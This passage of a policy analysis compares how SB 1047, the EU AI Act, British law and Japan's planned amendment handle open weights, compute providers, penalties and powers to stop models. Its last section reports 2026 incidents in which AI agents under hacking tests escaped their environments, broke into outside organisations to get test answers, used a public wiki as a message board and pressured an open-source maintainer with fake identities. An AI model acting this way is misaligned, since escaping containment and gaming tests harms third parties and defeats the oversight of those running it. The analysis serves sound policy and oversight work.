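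This works well for a Japanese retailer that uses an American company's API, but less well for open weights. A developer that publishes weights and runs no service might not be a service provider, even if thousands of Japanese companies use its model. The law could then reach no further upstream than the company that hosts the model in Japan. That company might also not get the lighter treatment for embedded AI, because no law would have ensured the model's safety before the company received it. Google had asked for open-weight and closed models to be treated equally, but the outline's definition of a service provider could make that difficult.

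### Irreversible release in the UK

The House of Commons' business committee listed irreversible release as a separate gap in the UK's arrangements because nobody can recall published weights. Most product regulators, by contrast, can act after a sale, for example by ordering a carmaker to recall faulty cars or telling pharmacies to stop selling a medicine.

A check is effective only before the weights are published. If officials learned of a danger after that, even a power to halt deployment would come too late. A developer could reduce the risk by first running the model on its own servers for several months, so that people could find problems while the developer could still withdraw it. No British law requires this, and SB 1047 did not explicitly require it either.

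### The open-source objection to SB 1047

The open-source community complained that SB 1047 would force developers to build a kill switch into the models they published, and that nobody would want to build a business on a model that a company in California could turn off. The privacy committee's staff rejected this reading of the bill in June 2024, saying that downloaded models would not contain "an immutable kill switch".

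The text at the time was less clear than the staff's promise. It limited the shutdown of derivatives to those the developer controlled, but put no such limit on the covered model. The final text resolved this by referring to "a covered model controlled by a developer".

The $10 million threshold also helped, because a university or start-up could spend less than that on fine-tuning a large model without counting as a developer under the bill. So did the change from "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care", because a company can take care before publishing its weights but cannot give an assurance about what millions of people will do with them. The final bill also kept a seat for the open-source community on the Board of Frontier Models, which would have approved the state's new thresholds and guidance.

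The amendments mostly failed to address the more serious objection, which was that SB 1047 could leave small developers without new models to work with, even if it gave them no new duties. Small developers rarely train frontier models, so they depend on a few large companies that give theirs away. Those companies earn little directly from an open release, and the bill would have held them responsible for modifications they couldn't see or prevent. A cautious legal department might have advised them to stop publishing their largest models.

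Supporters of the bill could reply that this effect was partly intended, because a company shouldn't publish a model if doing so poses an unreasonable risk of mass casualties. That reply is right for a model known to be dangerous. The case is harder when nobody can confidently measure a model's abilities, because the same uncertainty would keep an open model from being published but leave a closed one on sale.

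### Capable open-weight models since 2024

In January 2025, four months after the veto, the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1. It purportedly cost only $6 million to train, though CSIS notes that the work behind it seems to have cost much more in total. UK AISI's tests showed that by 2026 the best Chinese open-weight models were only months behind closed ones in hacking.

This strengthens the critics' argument that one state can't decide whether a capability becomes public. If an American company held back its weights under SB 1047, users could download a similar Chinese model a few months later. The law would only have delayed access to the capability, and California would have lost the benefits of the American release.

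It also makes the supporters' warnings more credible. In 2024 they worried about models that did not exist yet, and critics could call the danger speculative. Open-weight models are now approaching the abilities that led Britain's cyber defense agency to warn every organization. A delay of several months is also useful if hospitals and banks use it to fix the flaws already found using closed models.

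The spread of cheap models would have weakened SB 1047 through the bill's exclusion for publicly accessible information. The exclusion covered information available from any source "other than a covered model", and a model that cost $6 million would not have been a covered model. If such a model gave the steps for making a toxin to anyone who asked, the developer of a much larger model could have argued that those steps were already public.

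SB 1047 also had no rule for distillation, in which a company trains one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Distillation would not have counted as fine-tuning, because it does not change the stronger model's weights. An early version of New York's RAISE Act, a similar state bill, did cover distilled models that cost at least $5 million in computing power. Legislators later removed the clause. CSIS thinks they probably realized that other techniques could also produce small, dangerous models that the clause would not cover.

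### The companies that rent out computing power

When neither the developer nor the modifier can stop a model, the company whose computers it runs on sometimes can. SB 1047 was the only one of the regimes compared here to give such companies duties. The operator of a computing cluster needed written procedures for customers who used enough computing power to train a covered model. Under these procedures, the operator had to:

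- record the customer's identity, business purpose, payment details, email address and telephone number
- assess whether the customer intended to train a covered model
- check the information and repeat the assessment each time a customer used that much computing power again
- keep the internet addresses and times at which the customer logged in
- keep records of all this for seven years and show them to the Attorney General on request
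- be able to promptly cut off the computers that a customer was using to train or run models.

The operator would have checked who its customers were, much as banks do. It would not have had to refuse anyone or report a suspicious customer on its own initiative. Its records would mainly have helped the state find developers that had not come forward, including foreign ones that rented computers in California.

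The June version required operators to be able to cut off only computers that were training a covered model. The final text added computers that were running models, so an operator could have stopped a large customer's copy of an open-weight model even though the original developer could not. Legislators also dropped a June requirement that operators publish a uniform price schedule, which had more to do with competition than with safety.

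The definition of a cluster left out some facilities that could train a covered model. Its minimum of 10^20 operations per second equals 100,000 chips at 10^15 each, so at that speed a cluster of 50,000 chips would be exempt, though it could train a covered model in about two months. The same chips can perform several times as many operations per second at lower numerical precision, which would bring the cluster within the definition, but the bill didn't specify which precision to use. The duties would also have done little about companies such as Google that train models in their own data centers, since they have no customer to identify.

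According to CSIS, even the EU legislators who wanted the strictest rules never considered duties for computing providers. Japan's outline doesn't propose any, and the UK has none for the training of AI models. This is a missed opportunity, because large data centers are fewer, more expensive and harder to hide than copies of a model.

Checks on computing providers' customers work much better for training than for misuse. Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of chips for weeks, but someone using a downloaded copy to plan an attack needs only a few servers. SB 1047 would not have required the servers' operator to ask who that person was.

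## Penalties and powers to stop a model

Under SB 1047, California's Attorney General would have had to persuade a court to penalize a company that ignored a safety duty or order it to stop. The European Commission can fine providers itself and tell them to take a model off the market. No British or Japanese official can do either merely because a model is dangerous, though Japan's government now plans to add orders and penalties.

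### Lawsuits by California's Attorney General

Only the Attorney General could have sued a developer under SB 1047 for neglecting its safety duties. Under the text that the California Legislature passed, the Attorney General could have sought:

- a civil penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the model's training compute for a first violation, and up to 30% for each later one
- an injunction, which is a court order to do something or stop doing it
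- damages, including punitive damages
- legal fees and any other relief the court considered appropriate.

The bill allowed the civil penalty only for violations that caused death, bodily harm, property damage or theft, or that created an imminent risk or threat to public safety. The violation also had to occur on or after 1 January 2026, about a year after the bill would normally have taken effect.

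Under SB 1047, the Attorney General could have sought a penalty for some harms that were not critical harms. Suppose a developer neglected its cybersecurity, and thieves were therefore able to steal its model and use it to shut down hospitals, at a cost of $200 million. The Attorney General could have sought a penalty even though that cost is well below the bill's $500 million threshold for cyberattacks.

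A developer could have broken many of its duties without facing this penalty if there was no harm or imminent danger. If a company skipped its yearly audit, the Attorney General could have asked a court to order one and to make the company pay the state's legal fees. A company that ignored the order would have been in contempt of court. California judges can usually fine only $1,000 per act of contempt, though they can also jail people until they comply. The Attorney General might also have used the state's Unfair Competition Law, which allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. These sums are small for a company that has spent over $100 million on training.

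Injunctions would have been the stronger tool. A court could have ordered a developer to stop training, postpone a release or shut down a running model. The bill required developers to be able to shut down their models, so they would already have had the means to comply. In an emergency, a judge can issue a temporary order within a day or so. The Attorney General would still have needed evidence, which would have been hard to gather without state testers.

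The developer could have appealed. In California, an appeal normally suspends an order to do something, but not an order that forbids something, such as a release. A developer told to switch off a model that people were already using would probably have argued that switching it off counted as doing something. If the court had agreed, the model could have stayed online for months.

SB 1047 set no limit on damages. After a catastrophe, damages could have far exceeded the penalty, up to what the company could pay. Punitive damages would have required clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud.

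Companies that rented out computing power faced the same small penalties as auditors, capped at a total of $10 million for related violations. The Attorney General also had limited power over work for the federal government, because a developer's duties did not apply where they strictly conflicted with a federal contract.

### What the August 2024 amendments removed

Before August 2024, SB 1047 would have let the Attorney General seek a civil penalty for any violation, even one that had put no one in danger. In July, Anthropic asked legislators to sharply reduce enforcement before harm occurs. They did so for penalties but still let the Attorney General seek injunctions before harm occurs.

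An early version of the bill also listed deletion of the model and its weights among the orders a court could make. The final text doesn't mention deletion, though a court might have ordered it as "other relief". Legislators also removed the Frontier Model Division, which would have advised the Attorney General on possible violations.

The companies had a fair point about the duty of reasonable care. It was so vague that a state official could have sought tens of millions of dollars because a developer had run one set of tests instead of another. But the change also covered clear duties, such as hiring an auditor or reporting an incident within 72 hours. A modest fixed fine for breaking those would have been enough. California's later law, SB 53, has fines of up to $1 million.

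The remaining penalty would often have come too late, and 10% of a model's training cost is small compared with the harm from a mass-casualty attack. The imminent-risk condition could have let the Attorney General act earlier, but the bill did not define "imminent". Thieves who stole a model that could help with a biological weapon might need a year to use it, and a court might have decided that this danger was serious but not imminent.

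### The Board of Frontier Models

Under SB 1047, the main job of the Board of Frontier Models would have been to review the Government Operations Agency's compute thresholds, audit rules and safety guidance, none of which could have taken effect without its approval. The board would have had no direct power over companies. It could not have inspected a developer, demanded documents, imposed a fine or ordered a shutdown, and developers would not have needed its permission to release a model.

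The board would still have had some influence. Developers would have had to consider the agency's guidance, so the board could have made it easier for them to show reasonable care by rejecting a strict draft. If it had rejected the first new compute thresholds, the original ones would have stayed in force.

The board was to have nine members from 2026. The governor would have appointed five, subject to Senate confirmation: one from the open-source community, one from the AI industry, and one expert each in weapons of mass destruction, AI safety, and the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. The speaker of the Assembly would have chosen two academics, and the Senate Rules Committee would have chosen the other two members.

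No member could have had a financial interest in a company that the board regulated, so the industry member would probably have come from a smaller firm. The bill barred members from taking instructions from anyone, but whoever appointed them could have dismissed them at any time. A governor who disliked a proposed threshold could have removed five of the nine members, although the Senate would have had to confirm their replacements.

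### From an information request to a recall in the EU

The AI Act gives the Commission several powers over providers of general-purpose models, and the Commission can use these powers without going to court.

| Article | What the Commission can do | Trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Request documents and information | It needs them to assess compliance, or the scientific panel needs them for its work |
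| 92 | Evaluate the model, with access to it and even its source code | The information it has is not enough to assess compliance, or it is investigating systemic risks |
| 93 | Request compliance or risk reduction, or ask the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model | The measure is necessary and appropriate; risk reduction also requires a serious, substantiated concern from an evaluation |
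| 101 | Fine the provider | The provider broke the rules, gave false information, or refused information, access or a requested measure, either intentionally or negligently |

If the scientific panel warns the AI Office that a model gives detailed help with growing a dangerous virus, the office can ask the provider for its test results and set a deadline. In the request, the office must state the legal basis and purpose and warn the provider about fines for incorrect or misleading answers.

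The AI Office can then evaluate the model itself, but it must first consult the European Artificial Intelligence Board, which represents the member states. The Commission can appoint independent experts to do the testing. Evaluators may access the model through an API, the interface that software uses to send it requests, or by deeper technical means.

Before requesting information, access or corrective measures, the office may open a "structured dialogue" with the provider. In talks about corrective measures, the provider of a model with systemic risk can offer commitments, such as blocking certain questions about viruses and repeating its tests. The Commission can make these commitments binding by decision and declare that it has no further grounds to act. This could be quicker than a dispute over fines, as long as the office's staff can recognize a weak offer.

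If no acceptable solution emerges, the Commission can ask the provider to restrict the model, for instance to vetted laboratories. It can also ask the provider to withdraw the model, which stops further supply, or to recall it. A recall is meant to return or disable copies that customers already have, though it would do little about downloaded weights.

Under Article 93, the Commission can ask for risk reduction only after finding a serious concern in an evaluation. Oddly, the article doesn't explicitly require an evaluation before a withdrawal or recall, which are more drastic. The Commission would still have to show that the measure was necessary and proportionate. It would probably evaluate the model first in most cases, but the wording allows it to act faster in an emergency.

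The article also calls these measures requests, and the Commission can't switch off a model itself. If a provider refuses, the Commission's main response under the Act is a fine. A California court could have jailed executives for contempt, which is harder than a fine for a wealthy company to treat as a business expense. SB 1047 also covered models used only in-house, while the Commission can't withdraw a model that was never on the EU market.

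### Fines and appeals in the EU

The maximum fine is 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Unlike SB 1047's civil penalty, it can be imposed even if no one was harmed or endangered. Stan notes that a provider can be fined just for refusing an information request. The Commission must consider how serious the violation was and how long it lasted, so the fine for a late document should be far below the maximum.

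The Commission must send a provider its preliminary findings and let the provider respond before imposing a fine. It must also give the provider at least ten working days to comment before taking measures against a model, unless the matter is too urgent.

A provider can challenge a fine or another binding decision at the EU's General Court, normally within two months. The court can cancel, reduce or increase a fine. The provider can then appeal to the Court of Justice, but only on points of law. A challenge doesn't automatically suspend the Commission's decision, so a provider that wants to keep its model on the market in the meantime must ask the court for a temporary order. It is less clear whether a provider could challenge an information request before being fined, since EU courts review only acts with binding legal effects.

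### What British authorities can already do

Several British authorities can impose very large fines on a frontier developer, though not for releasing an unsafe model:

- The data protection authority can order a company to stop using personal data, and fine it up to £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.
- Ofcom can fine online services up to £18 million or 10% of their qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is higher, and ask a court to block them. Its powers cover search engines and services where users share content, so they apply to only some chatbots.
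- The Competition and Markets Authority can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover for breaking consumer law, for example by misleading customers about what a product does.
- Ministers can block or unwind acquisitions that threaten national security, including some purchases of technology. This could stop a British laboratory from selling its model's weights to a hostile buyer.

Regulators can sometimes use these powers to take a model offline for reasons unrelated to catastrophic risk. In 2023, Italy's data protection authority used similar privacy law to get ChatGPT suspended there for about a month. A British regulator could try the same, but only if there were a privacy violation. Privacy law would be of little use against a model that had been trained and run lawfully but could help someone make a nerve agent.

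The government could use the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, which lets ministers make emergency regulations when an event threatens serious damage to human welfare, the environment or security, and existing law may not be enough. They might use it to shut down a data center whose AI agents were attacking hospitals. The regulations lapse after 30 days at most, or after seven if Parliament doesn't approve them, though ministers can make new ones. Because the emergency must have begun or be about to begin, the Act is a poor way to stop the release of a model that might be misused months later.

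British law therefore provides no ordinary power to delay, restrict or withdraw a model because of what it can do, or to fine a developer for skipping safety tests. The inspection clause that the government proposed in October 2026 would help with access but would not create either power.

### Japan's Article 16

Article 16 of Japan's AI Promotion Act lets officials investigate companies, advise them and take "other necessary measures", but the Act has no penalty to enforce those measures.

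Some companies declined to cooperate with inquiries under this article, according to the working group's outline of 18 November 2026, and the government could do little more than repeat its requests.

The working group had discussed other gaps at its first meeting, on 28 October. According to 日本時事新聞, members pointed out that sector laws mostly cover the use of AI and leave development and experiments without rules. They also discussed emergency orders and direct penalties where public safety is at stake, and what to do about open-weight models whose developer nobody can identify. Other members wanted restraint. One view was that companies would hold back if they couldn't tell whether a law covered them.

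### The November 2026 amendment

The government's first draft, on 11 November, had four elements. A week later, the outline had five:

- a duty to take measures to keep AI safe from the specified risks
- a duty to report serious harm, and a power for the government to demand reports
- powers to recommend safety measures and to order them
- penalties for breaking the reporting duty or defying an order
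- a larger role for Japan AISI.

The working group called the penalties "indirect". A company would be punished only for failing to respond to the government afterwards, not for neglecting safety in itself. It isn't entirely clear what would trigger a penalty. The outline's explanation of its approach refers to companies that ignore a recommendation or a demand for a report, as 日本時事新聞 reports, but the list of elements refers to the reporting duty and orders. A company that considers a recommendation mistaken would want to know whether it could refuse and wait for an order.

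Later reports suggest that a company could ignore the government's first recommendation without penalty. Jiji Press (2026), in *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties*, reported that a government panel outlined a draft bill on 27 November, which the government wants to finalize early and submit to parliament. Two days later, the Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026), in *日本拟修改人工智能法*, summarized a report by the Japanese news agency Kyodo. According to that summary, the government would first recommend improvements, then issue an order if the company ignored them, and impose a penalty only if the company defied the order.

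Under the safety measures in the Kyodo report, a provider would have to make its AI refuse questions about topics such as cyberattack methods and making biological weapons. It would also have to prevent the AI from exceeding its limits, for example by breaking into another company's servers. People who only use AI would not face penalties.

*Japan Gives Its AI Law Teeth* (Faisal, 2026) reports maximum penalties of a ¥100 million fine (about $628,000) and a year in prison for individuals. It also lists on-site inspections, penalties for false reports and the public naming of companies that don't comply. The 18 November outline, Jiji's report and IT之家's summary of Kyodo's report contain no amounts, so the figures are best treated as unconfirmed until the government publishes the bill.

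It is also unclear whether an order could require a provider to take a model offline. A power to order safety measures might include suspending a service until the provider fixes the problem, but a company could argue that the power covers only improvements to safeguards. The bill should settle this, because a provider that can't fix a dangerous model quickly needs to know whether it must switch the model off.

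### The maximum for one company

Take a company that spent $500 million on computing power to train its model and has a worldwide turnover of $20 billion a year. Under SB 1047, the maximum for a first violation is:

10% × $500 million = $50 million

For a later violation, it is:

30% × $500 million = $150 million

Under the AI Act, it is:

3% × $20 billion = $600 million

| Regime | Maximum | Time the company needs to take in that much turnover |
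|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, first violation | $50 million | 22 hours |
| SB 1047, each later violation | $150 million | Under 3 days |
| AI Act | $600 million | 11 days |
| Japan, reported draft | $0.6 million | Under 17 minutes |
| Japan, current AI Promotion Act | None | None |
| UK, frontier AI | None | None |

The UK's "none" applies only to model safety. For a serious breach of data protection law, the same company could be fined up to $800 million, more than the AI Act's maximum for failing to control a systemic risk.

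SB 1047's maximum penalty would sometimes exceed the EU's. For a model that cost $500 million to train, it would be higher if the company's turnover was below about $1.7 billion for a first violation, or below $5 billion for a later one. A start-up with that training cost and only $100 million of turnover would face up to $50 million for a first violation in California, but no more than €15 million in the EU. SB 1047's formula suits young AI companies, which often spend heavily on training before they have much revenue, while the EU's is better for large, established companies whose training costs are a small share of turnover.

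SB 1047's penalty would also have shrunk as computing became cheaper. If the company trained the same model later at half the price, the maximum penalty for a first violation would have been $25 million, though the model could do just as much damage.

None of these fines is likely to deter the $20 billion company by itself if an early release could win it a large share of the market. Losing sales would be more serious. If the company earns a quarter of its turnover in the EU and all of that revenue depends on the model, a withdrawal would cost it about $14 million a day. After six weeks, it would have lost as much as the maximum fine. A California injunction that halted sales everywhere could have cost it about $55 million a day, more than the penalty for a first violation. The power to stop a model is therefore a stronger threat to this company than the fines, as long as officials have the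 evidence to use it and are willing to do so.

### Guidance, penalties and Japan's experience

Japan is the best test of the argument for guidance because its government chose that approach deliberately. In November 2025, the Cabinet Office was still presenting the AI Promotion Act as a model for the world, meant to make Japan the easiest place to develop and use AI. Existing criminal and sector laws would deal with most harms, and officials would advise companies about the rest.

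Japan has good reasons to start with guidelines that carry no penalties. Ministries can revise guidelines much faster than parliament can amend a law, and they have updated the AI Guidelines for Business about once a year. Companies may also speak more openly with officials who can't punish them. And a law that Japan couldn't enforce abroad would mainly burden Japanese developers.

The refusals under Article 16 are a serious problem for this approach because officials can't give useful advice about a danger they don't know about. As with UK AISI's voluntary tests, the companies with the most to hide are free to refuse.

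The evidence is still limited. The Act had been fully in force for less than 15 months when the working group published its outline, and members thought voluntary information gathering worked in some areas. The refusals show that officials need a way to compel answers, which supports penalties for withholding information. Because the refusals aren't evidence that companies ignored good safety advice, the case for penalizing inadequate safeguards has to depend more on how severe the possible harm is.

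The government has drawn a similarly limited conclusion. IT之家's earlier account of Kyodo's reporting, from 12 November, says the reform is meant to deal with companies that refuse to discuss a problem. According to the outline, regulating AI development and use as such is "not appropriate", and the policy of promoting AI does not need to change. Soft law would remain the norm except for a few grave risks.

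Some critics think this leaves too much to companies' goodwill. In August 2026, a government expert panel approved transparency principles for companies that develop or offer generative AI, partly because of copyright concerns. The principles have no legal force or penalties. *生成ＡＩ規制骨抜き* (2026), in the Japanese Communist Party's newspaper しんぶん赤旗, called the regulation toothless. The planned amendment covers only catastrophic harms, so it would not help the artists and writers behind this complaint.

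The companies disagree about how far the rules should go. At the 11 November hearing, Anthropic's Japanese branch told the working group that voluntary efforts were not enough and supported clear rules for the most advanced developers, including mandatory incident reports and a risk report every six months. Google warned against a rigid approach and asked the government not to impose duties before a model's release. It wanted any incident reporting limited to cases such as those that had caused serious harm in Japan. A rule that narrow would keep officials from learning about near misses, which are often the best warning of a larger failure.

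Indirect penalties are a reasonable compromise for most problems. A company that receives an order knows exactly what it must fix, and it is not penalized for honest mistakes if it corrects them. The approach is much weaker against a sudden catastrophe, because a company could neglect its safeguards until the day of an attack without defying an order. Japan's criminal law on professional negligence might then apply, but prosecutors would have to prove that particular people were careless and that their carelessness caused the deaths.

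If the reported ¥100 million cap is correct, it is too low to matter to a company with billions of dollars in revenue. The prison term would mainly affect managers in Japan, because Japan's extradition treaty with the United States covers only crimes punishable by more than a year in prison. Public naming could have more effect, since a Japanese bank or ministry might hesitate to buy from a provider the government had named for defying a safety order. That would put pressure on OpenAI or Google, which want Japanese customers, but very little on a developer that only publishes its model weights.

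## How each regime applies to the 2026 agent incidents

In the summer of 2026, AI agents got out of their test environments and broke into other organizations' systems. The incidents are a hard case for all four regimes because they happened during testing, not after a release, and because the damage was real but far from catastrophic.

### What happened

On 16 July, Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI revealed that its own agents had carried out the attack. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) reports that the attack happened during a test of how well the models could hack. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous requests and had put the agents in an environment without internet access. The agents got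 out and broke into Hugging Face to get the answers to the test, seemingly without being told to.

The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful model that OpenAI had not released. According to *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026), OpenAI later attributed the "broadest confirmed role" in a technical report to a research model that it used only internally.

Anthropic then checked its own past tests. On 31 July it said that its models had hacked three outside organizations (Fortune, 2026). *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies*, an unsigned online article, reports that the review covered 141,006 test runs. Six of them had gone wrong, the earliest in April.

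More cases came to light in September. OpenAI's agents had attacked RubyGems, a software distribution service, in May. Google said a Gemini model had entered three companies' systems during a security test after guessing credentials that it treated as part of the exercise (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*).

### The EU's requests and planned investigations

The European Commission was already talking to OpenAI and Anthropic when its enforcement powers began on 2 August. OpenAI had also told the AI Office about the Hugging Face breach. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Herbosch and Bastians (2026) argue that the AI Act required a report in this case but might not require one in future cases.

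The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to more than 30 providers in late August. The two companies at the center of the incidents may not have received one. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reports that the Commission left out some developers because it had been in close dialogue with them.

On 5 September, OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used a wiki in the Austrian city of Graz as a message board. Two days later, the Commission said that OpenAI had filed an incident report about it. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier would not say when the report had arrived (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The date matters because the Act requires reports "without undue delay", and OpenAI's leadership had reportedly known about the wiki for weeks. Soares notes that the Commission acknowledged that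 OpenAI had not filed a required report on the RubyGems attack.

The Commission's tone hardened on 11 September, when Regnier said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and pointed out that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases. When journalists asked about a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive to slow AI development, a spokesperson said the EU already had "everything in place" to enforce safeguards.

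In October, the AI Office sent both companies formal requests after finding the documents they had provided voluntarily insufficient, according to *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026), which cites Euronews. On 9 October, the Act's scientific panel met to discuss loss-of-control incidents. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, told the panel that the office's requests to leading developers covered security, including whether models run in environments they can't break out of.

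Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or be delayed until January. The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). A formal investigation would follow the procedures in the European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), which took effect on 10 August. They cover how a case opens and closes, what the company can see in the file and how it can answer preliminary findings.

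The break-ins at Hugging Face and the three organizations that Anthropic named happened before 2 August, when the Commission gained the power to impose fines, so the providers could argue that they can't be fined retroactively. A missing report is a simpler case, because a provider that should have filed one in May and still hadn't by September was breaking the rule after that power began. The Commission may therefore find it easier to penalize OpenAI's failure to report the RubyGems attack than the much better-known attack on Hugging Face, provided that the RubyGems attack did enough harm to count as a serious incident.

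### Does the AI Act cover a model in testing?

The AI Act exempts research, testing and development of models that are not yet on the market. The exemption does not cover real-world testing, but MLex (2026), a regulatory news service, finds it unclear what follows when a model escapes from a test that was supposed to be contained.

The text of the Act gives the companies a strong argument. The law firm Quinn Emanuel points out that the Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. If the internal-only model falls outside that definition, the duties for general-purpose models can't apply to it. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels whom Soares interviewed, calls the Act product legislation, built around the moment when a company places something on the market.

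The exception for real-world testing helps the Commission less than it seems to. The Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of an AI system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulated environment. OpenAI had planned a test inside a closed environment and did not intend the agents to escape.

The Commission takes a broader view. It told Soares that the safety duties apply to a model "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". This position predates the incidents and appears in *Generally Speaking* (2025), a guide for providers by the law firm Arnold & Porter. Other parts of the Act support it. A provider may have to notify the Commission about a model before training starts, and Article 55 covers risks from development. Neither rule would make much sense if the Act ignored everything before release.

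Each side is probably right about a different kind of model. If a company develops a model for sale in the EU, the EU can reasonably require precautions during training and testing, when many of the risks arise. The Commission's position is much weaker for a model that the company never intends to release.

Even then, the exclusion has limits. The law firm Weil notes that internal use can bring a model into scope if it affects individuals' rights. An agent that breaks into a platform could affect the rights of people whose data the platform holds. This may be one reason the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic whether the breaches had hit any organizations in the EU. The wiki in Graz clearly qualifies as an organization in the EU, though using it as a message board is far less serious than breaking into a company.

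The Commission might also avoid the hardest question by focusing on GPT-5.6 Sol, since Arnold and Llerena describe only the other model as unreleased. If GPT-5.6 Sol was already on the EU market in July, OpenAI was testing a released product, and the exemption for work before release would not apply. The people who spoke to Bloomberg suggested getting around the exemption another way, by treating the incidents as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

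Under both approaches, the Act would be hardest to apply to the internal-only model, which had the broadest role in the attack. A company could respond by keeping its most dangerous models in-house, where they would face fewer rules than a weaker model on sale.

Even if the Commission won the argument over scope, it would still lack a good remedy, because a model that was never on the market can't be withdrawn from it. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin told Soares that a provider can also say it has shut down the model and moved on to another. He suggests that regulators spell out what they could require instead, such as cutting off a model's internet access until the company fixes the problem. That would address the failure itself, whereas a recall would mostly hurt customers.

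Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, thinks the legal powers are sufficient but the AI Office needs more resources and political support to use them. More staff would help the office read the companies' replies, but only the EU's courts can settle what the exemption means, and a case could take years.

### SB 1047 and the same facts

No court has interpreted SB 1047, so any application of it to these events is only one reading of the text that the California Legislature passed. It also requires assuming that the bill had become law and that the models involved had cost enough and used enough compute to be covered. Neither company has published figures that would show whether its models met the cost and compute thresholds, but frontier models in 2026 plausibly met both.

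On these assumptions, SB 1047 avoids most of the EU's difficulty. Its duties on security, shutdown and the protocol began before training and did not depend on a later release, so they would already have applied when OpenAI ran its hacking test.

The cybersecurity duty is an imperfect fit for the July incident. It was meant to prevent "unauthorized access to, misuse of, or unsafe post-training modifications of" the model. That mainly covers protecting a model from people, whereas in July other people needed protection from the model. A better basis is the duty to take reasonable care to implement "other appropriate measures" to keep a model from posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Those measures would surely include containing an agent that is very good at hacking.

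The ban on using a dangerous model did not apply to "reasonable evaluation", so OpenAI could legally have tested a model that it was not allowed to release. California's Attorney General might have replied that the evaluation wasn't reasonable, because OpenAI had removed the safeguards and relied on a single environment to contain the agents. But developers would run fewer realistic hacking tests if courts second-guessed them too readily. The reliance on a single environment is a stronger ground for complaint than the removal of the safeguards.

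SB 1047's definition of a safety incident has two parts, and the Hugging Face attack easily meets one of them. The agents acted autonomously in a way no user had requested, and the technical controls failed, either of which would be enough to meet that part.

The other part, that the incident "demonstrably increases the risk of a critical harm", is harder to meet. Arnold and Llerena thought a similar phrase in later state laws was the most difficult element to satisfy, since the attack caused limited financial harm and no injuries. OpenAI could also have argued that the attack only revealed an existing risk, since the agents were no better at hacking afterwards than before.

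The risk rose while the agents were loose. A capable hacking agent without safeguards had moved from a closed environment to the internet, where it pursued a goal by whatever means it found. It went after test answers, but a hospital's network could have been in its way. The better reading is that OpenAI would have had to report the attack, though its lawyers would have had a respectable argument for not reporting it.

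SB 1047's 72-hour deadline for reporting to the Attorney General would have depended on when OpenAI connected the attack to its own agents. If it did so on 16 July, the day Hugging Face went public, the report would have been due by 19 July, two days before OpenAI's own announcement. If it made the connection only on the day of that announcement, 21 July, it would have had until 24 July, so the Attorney General might have heard up to three days after the public.

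Anthropic's case shows a weakness in this rule. If one of its runs went wrong in April and nobody noticed until a review in late July, the reporting period would have started in July. A developer that rarely read its logs would have had fewer incidents to report, though someone could have argued that the logs themselves were enough to establish a reasonable belief. SB 1047's yearly audit might have caught poor monitoring, but the bill did not explicitly require developers to monitor agents during a test.

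The attack was far from a critical harm, but SB 1047's penalty clause also covered violations that caused "harm to property" or "theft or misappropriation of property". Compromising part of a company's systems and taking test answers could plausibly count as either, although a court would have had to decide whether this kind of data is property.

The main obstacle is that the violation itself had to cause the harm. A late report could not have caused a break-in that was already over. A failure to take reasonable care could have caused it, but the duty of care covered only critical harm, so the Attorney General would have had to prove an unreasonable risk of critical harm to penalize a much smaller loss.

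A case based on OpenAI's own protocol would be easier. If the protocol had promised that hacking tests would run without any route to the internet, and staff had left one open, the company would have failed to follow it, and that failure would have led directly to the break-in. However, the agents got out through a flaw that nobody had known about, so if OpenAI had followed a sensible protocol, there might have been no violation.

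For the cheapest model the bill could cover, the maximum penalty for a first violation was about $10 million. A court order would probably have been more useful. The Attorney General could have asked a judge to stop similar tests until the company had improved its containment, without waiting for another victim. But without technical staff, the state would have struggled to show that the containment was inadequate.

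### What Britain could ask for

The UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament about the incidents on 7 September. In *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026), he lists incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and UK AISI. He explains that the operators had given each agent a task and left it to work for hours or days with little or no further human involvement.

The institute's own incident took place on 28 July, a week after OpenAI's announcement. Its staff ran one hacking challenge 122 times on several models. In 10 of those runs, about 8%, an agent took unauthorized action against real people and organizations on the internet. In *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*, Dunton (2026) reports that agents tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and created fake identities to pressure its maintainer. Most of these runs used Anthropic's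 Mythos 5, and the rest used GPT-5.6 Sol.

UK AISI accepted some of the blame. The task was very hard, and errors in the setup sometimes led agents to believe it had no permitted solution. This doesn't fully explain the behavior, because some agents did the same when they had the instructions they needed. The institute also said that active monitoring would have revealed the behavior sooner and that it would look to introduce it.

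In this incident, a government team of specialists made a similar mistake, which makes it harder to blame the summer's events on carelessness at two companies. None of the regimes would cover a public body that tests companies' models. SB 1047's safety duties fell on nongovernmental developers, the EU's fall on providers, and Britain has no frontier AI law that could apply to its own institute.

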